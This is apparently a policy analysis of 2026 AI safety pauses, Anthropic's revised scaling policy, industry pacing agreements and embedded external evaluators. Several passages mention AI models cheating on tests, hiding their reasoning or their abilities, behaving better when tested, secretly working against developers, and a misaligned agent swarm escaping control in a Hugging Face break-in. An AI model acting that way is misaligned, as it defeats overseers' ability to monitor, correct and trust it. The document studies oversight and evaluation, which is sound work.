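To slow recursive self-improvement, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Business Standard attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

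The wait matters more when new models arrive more often. If a new model arrives every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8%, while a 90-day wait could lengthen it by half. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, even a 14-day wait could lengthen it by nearly half. These are upper limits because an older model can keep helping during the wait. The rule therefore restricts Anthropic little now but would restrict it much more if AI began rapidly improving itself. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

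No rival announced a matching delay that day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They also agreed to publish a measure of their models' progress, even though it is commercially sensitive. This helps rivals judge how far along OpenAI is, but it does not slow OpenAI down.

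Google released several Gemini 4 models in October and November while Anthropic was postponing its next model, so customers who wanted a new model could get one from Google. But a model released in November finished most of its training earlier, so these releases are weak evidence of whether Google has slowed work on the next generation.

Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, though the rise may have had other causes, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

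### What staff did

Some employees left. An OpenAI researcher resigned over ethical concerns in February 2026, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher announced his departure the same week. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and asked colleagues to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

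Coxon was a fairly junior researcher, but some senior people shared his concern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stayed at the company, but KEYT reports that he had warned a few days earlier that AI was improving faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it.

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought technical work could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees worried that models were learning to cheat on tests and hide their reasoning, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes the Axios report.

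Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, too few to establish what share of staff held these views, since Anthropic alone has thousands of employees. Outsiders also cannot examine the models. Amodei later confirmed part of the report in his essay, including the changed release schedule, according to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports one proposal to keep the most powerful models for internal use and another to offer them only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Withholding a model from the public, as with Mythos Preview, protects against misuse by customers but does little to stop the model from escaping its developer's control.

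It is hard to tell how much dissent changed. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the summer's training pauses to the employees' joint letter of July, but the pauses also followed serious incidents. The link is clearer for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of concerns its own researchers had raised, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Employees who object from inside can point to a failed test before a release, which they can no longer do after resigning.

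### Why companies held back

A desire for publicity may explain some of the restraint. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares when they disclosed their summer pauses. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' view that warnings of disaster exaggerate the products' power, raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that favours large incumbents. But its reporters spoke to dozens of insiders over several months and thought their fear was real. Amodei's November essay was also published too late to help with the share sale, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, although a listed company still cares about its share price.

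Government pressure fits the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra best. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on AI agents that week, and Florida had been suing the company since June. But Trump had just ruled out "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had more to fear from Congress and the courts than from the White House. (Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June was not voluntary restraint, because export-control orders forced it.)

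When a company lacks the computing power to serve every customer, it loses less by restricting an expensive new model, and postponing a training run frees computers for paying users. Such a shortage could have contributed to the Mythos restriction and the November delay, but neither company has published figures that would show whether it did. A shortage does not explain OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses more computing power.

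Conscience most naturally explains the decisions that no accident or official forced, such as those of February 2025 and November 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests, but says that at other times it does not, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its decisions in ways that are hard to see. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it made such decisions without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. If so, it paused without assurance that others would stop too. A purely selfish player in a stag hunt would have waited for that assurance unless it already trusted the others.

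Companies' leads over their rivals help explain how long they were willing to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes precautions only as far as its lead allows. The training pauses and delays of known length lasted between two and about six weeks, and the restriction on Mythos-class models lasted about two months. All were shorter than or about as long as the few months that Amodei says usually separate American developers. A 60- to 90-day wait before each new model could use up much of that lead, which may be why he wants the law to impose it on everyone. No company has yet voluntarily waited long enough to fall a full generation behind.

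## Do voluntary safety promises survive competition?

Most of the companies that paused in 2026 decided to do so at the time, so their rivals could not have counted on it. A promise can do more than an unexpected pause if it persuades a rival that the rival can be careful too without falling behind. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, when most of the dangers they had in mind still seemed distant.

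### What a promise has to do

To change a race between AI companies, a safety promise must be specific enough for people to agree on whether the company has kept it, and rivals must be able to check. Breaking the promise must also hurt the company more than it helps, and this must still be true when the company has to act.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes the outcome only if breaking it carries a penalty, such as losing customers and recruits. In a stag hunt, a company already wants to be careful if its rival is, so a promise only has to be believable. But a promise that nobody can check will do little to convince the rival.

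A safety promise has a low expected cost while the danger is distant. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that it will have to keep a promise to pause, and the pause would cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, so the promise is worth making if it earns $200 million in goodwill. Once a model becomes dangerous enough to require the pause, the company faces the full $1 billion cost and has already received most of the goodwill. It will now keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than $1 billion. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that was best when the company made it is no longer best when the company has to carry it out.

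A promise to pause becomes more expensive to keep as a company grows. Anthropic was a small business when it first made such a promise, in September 2023. By 2026, a month's delay could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The policy relied on if-then commitments, promises to add safeguards or to stop if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

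The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although the clause was in a footnote and many readers took the promise to be binding.

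The early breaches were minor. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models might help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it had to add much stronger safeguards for the first time. It added them, including classifiers that screen for such requests. That month, it also narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from users who trick a model into helping, and much less from theft. This is plausible, but the company still relaxed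 part of the standard just as it had to meet it.

The next threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement, though Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

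### What the company will do alone

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop and divided its safeguards into two lists. The first covers what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second covers what it thinks every developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the measures in the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

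| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to every developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training to make known kinds of biological or chemical weapon | Keep its existing protections at least as strong | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Publish its assessment of the risk and its monitoring | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
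| AI replaces or dramatically speeds up top research teams | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that even leading states, malicious insiders or the AI itself are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The two lists are most similar for the weapons in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most for automated research, where Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

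An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automated research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
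| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A company following the first rule acts like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking precautions only as far as its lead allows. Under the second rule, Anthropic will be careful if everyone else is, as in a stag hunt, where each player does best to cooperate if the others do. Neither rule applies when several developers are nearly level and one of them is careless. Competition puts the most pressure on safety in that situation, and Anthropic has not committed to waiting then.

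Since version 3.1, in April, the appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has stated that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no rule requires it. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, keeps this wording and the three rules on competitors.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason is that a lone pause could backfire. If one developer stopped while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's argument depends on the remaining labs being less careful as well as faster, and Gan's model leaves out differences in how careful labs are.

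Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties when it announced version 3.0. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the think tank RAND judged the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible".

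Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. They disliked the revision at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy.

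They still consider the end of the promise a real loss. While it was in force, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and a pause would have shown publicly that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A published report that admits a high risk is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without copying Anthropic's new reports. They think a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for binding rules.

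Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the harsher charge that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made it harder to build trust between companies and governments later. He gives the company credit for announcing this in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision but was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, regards those specific commitments as a mistake. In a second article, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers must trust its judgement.

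The exception in the footnote lets Anthropic argue that it did not break the letter of its policy. But the company benefited from the impression that the promise was firm, which Williams and Freund say it failed to correct. It also withdrew the promise before reaching the capability levels at which keeping it would have been most expensive, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Customers do not seem to have punished the company much, since its revenue kept growing rapidly.

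### What rivals' promises depend on

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had qualified their promises before Anthropic's revision. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends its safeguards for the whole industry and says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

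| Framework | Starting point | What a rival's conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Strict safeguards | A careless rival may lead it to lower them |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 onwards | More modest safeguards | Careful rivals, or a clear lead, commit it to raise them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Strict safeguards | A careless rival may lead it to lower them, after a public announcement |
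| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safeguards recommended to all | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |

Under a rule like OpenAI's, developers start out careful, but one careless company can release the others from their promises. OpenAI's public announcement would at least give customers and governments a chance to object. Under Anthropic's newer rule, developers start out less careful, and one careless company can keep them all from becoming more careful. If every developer waits for strong evidence that all the others are safe, there might be no one who moves first, even if they would all prefer to be careful together.

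### A threshold arrives

Since July, Anthropic's threshold for automated research has required AI progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it had observed without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling. AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

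In August, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimate was so close to 2 that a promise to stop there would have depended on a difference too small to measure reliably.

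On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner also found that Anthropic had changed its warning to investors. In October it wrote that it might notice such an acceleration too late, and in November it admitted that it had done so before.

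This declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. But as Williams and Freund's point about incentives implies, it is easier to declare that a threshold has been reached when doing so no longer triggers a pause. Under version 3.4, the company has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safer. Three weeks later, it nevertheless announced that it had postponed its next training run. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

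Outsiders cannot check the declaration for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. Competition can therefore weaken even a promise to be open, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up.

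### Which promises companies have kept

Anthropic has so far kept its promise to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. The first came out with version 3.0 in February and the second in mid-August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased model as well as released ones. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it runs to 186 pages and discloses an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had failed to notice earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, since Anthropic revealed alarming facts it could have kept to itself.

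Anthropic has also invited outside review before its policy required it. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require a review, but METR (2026) published a review of part of the February report in May. Anthropic also met one of its published safety goals almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The company compared this system with outsiders who had searched for such workarounds in return for rewards between April and September. But Anthropic sets and can revise these goals, and it grades its own progress, so meeting one early may partly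 mean that the target was easy.

Other companies' records are more mixed. Fifteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to grade what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company can protect its models well without publishing how, so the scores partly measure openness, but they show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word.

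At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Twelve companies now have such frameworks, though not all of them were among the 16. SaferAI gave the best framework 35% for the quality of the plan, but did not grade whether the company follows it. The promise not to proceed is much harder to assess because each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, so an outsider could seldom prove a breach.

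The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five companies got D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent loss of control or a similar catastrophe. The grades depend on the judgement of the institute's expert reviewers, but companies again did worst where keeping their promises would require the biggest sacrifices.

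### The pledges of autumn 2026

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text sets out four layers of control:

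- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Rivals would learn little from an audit that goes only to the audited company's board. The companies also did not agree on a level of danger at which they would stop.

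After two months, there is little evidence of compliance. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which fits the third layer, but the company had committed to this before it signed. Outside testing was also spreading before the Accord. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test their internal models and read the models' reasoning, although each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published.

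Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but Google, Meta, the United States and China were not. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The promise to share alerts is fairly specific, and its value will become clear at the next serious incident. The promise of testing is weaker because each company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate.

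### Why publishing lasts and stopping does not

Promises to publish safety information and to test models have lasted best, though what companies publish is often incomplete. Keeping these promises is a small burden compared with delaying a release by a month, and anyone can notice when a report is late. A growing number of laws also require companies to publish safety frameworks, so a company would often gain nothing by dropping its promise to publish.

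A promise to stop requires a company to give up far more, and the company usually decides for itself whether the conditions for stopping have been met. Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind made theirs depend on what others do. No major developer is known to have kept an unconditional promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability. But the pauses of 2026 show that companies are sometimes willing to stop even when they won't commit to it in advance. Without that commitment, their rivals have less reason to stop too, because they cannot know how long a pause will last or whether there will be another.

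Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors is more promising. The wait begins with an event that an embedded evaluator could observe and lasts for a fixed time, so nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. But if AI began rapidly improving itself, Anthropic would lose far more progress by waiting and would again have a strong reason to abandon the commitment.

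## Can rival companies agree to slow down together?

A company that pauses without knowing what its rivals will do bears the whole burden. An agreement would share the burden and, as in a stag hunt, give each company the assurance it needs that the others will pause too. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to make such an agreement possible.

### The employees' letter

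*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because AI companies may be close to automating their own research. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. According to the letter, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody can yet deliberately slow the whole frontier. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, while Fudenberg and Koh cite 1,386, presumably from a later count.

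Many signatories have a say in how fast their companies develop AI. They include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Amodei.

The signatories' personal comments differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls the race "deadly" and wants companies to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed for a more limited reason: the letter helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He would like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved. Others mainly want time for society to understand what is happening.

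This kind of common knowledge would help in a stag hunt, where each company would rather slow down if it expects the others to do the same. But people can sign a request for tools even if they disagree about whether to slow down, and signing doesn't commit any company to using them.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12, calling for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

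Amodei saw little point in earlier calls for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter. He thought models were then too weak to act on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He thinks researchers now have plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

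1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

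Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right," which didn't commit his company to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the replies as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the full plan.

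The companies did start talking. Altman said on September 14 that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. In October, Altman presented three proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how.

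### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI published its own version. Pachocki proposed shared limits on November 22, and Altman and Brockman developed the idea in their November 30 essay. They want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

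Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

They propose basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave the *i*th token before seeing it, its perplexity over *N* tokens is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would combine it with other tests.

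Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, 10⁻⁴⁰. If one divides it into 40 tokens and the other into 50, their perplexities are 10 and 6.3, although they predicted the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this, but they also need to test the models on the same text and make sure it wasn't in any model's training data.

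Perplexity also does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could comply with a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable in other ways. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

In their essay, Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say where to set it, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They rely on standards that developers agree among themselves, whereas Amodei wants the law to set them.

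### The terms of a workable agreement

A pact needs a limit that companies can observe and that is hard to get around. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by an American law firm, mentions three possible limits from Amodei's proposal: the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also limit releases or base the limit on a test of what a model can do.

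| What the pact limits | What a checker would examine | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for a training run | Records of chips and training jobs | Find methods that achieve more with the same computing |
| Releases | Public products | Use stronger models internally |
| AI doing AI research | Logs of which models do which work | Describe research as ordinary programming |
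| A tested capability | Test results and the way staff ran the tests | Use a weak test, or a model that hides its ability |

Limiting releases is the easiest limit to check, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. Limiting AI's role in research would address the acceleration that worries Amodei most. It also requires the most intrusive checks, because nearly all the evidence is inside the company.

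Holland & Knight describe how a checkpoint might work. If a model can exploit software vulnerabilities without human help at an agreed success rate, its developer must meet certain alignment standards before it continues training or releases the model. The companies would have to choose the success rate in advance. Anthropic's close call over its threshold for automated research suggests they would also need a rule for borderline results.

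If a company cheated, its rivals could start racing again, but this threat works only if they notice quickly. The companies could hardly rely on a contract, because courts will not enforce one that breaks antitrust law. They could ask chipmakers or cloud providers to refuse to serve the offender, but a collective boycott could also be illegal.

A company that never joins a pact can catch up with its members. Suppose the members halve their speed while an outsider four months behind continues at full speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month, so it catches up after eight months. A pact among the leaders could therefore gain some time even if others refused to join, but probably not the year or two that Amodei wants. He considers regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that won't cooperate.

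### Evaluators inside the company

Outside assessors have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

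Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisor, while AI companies choose their evaluators and agree on the terms with them.

The most extensive arrangement so far is between Anthropic and METR. In October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

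Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has third-tier access.

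OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. The main arrangements at the two companies are:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions, and some information off limits |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
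| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
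| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same complaint. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She argues that staff help evaluators find things they would otherwise miss. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

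Apollo's terms show why such details matter. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot.

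Apollo used its freedom to speak within three weeks, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

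A rival that joined a pact with OpenAI would want to know whether evaluators could follow a concern from one model to another. For now, this dispute gives it reason to doubt that they could.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR says it took no payment for its autumn assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic describes this work as separate from the embedded evaluators, but it is the best evidence so far of what such access can achieve.

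The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the speedup below a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Without an outside reader, the public might never have learned that Anthropic was unsure. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers still had to take METR's conclusions on trust.

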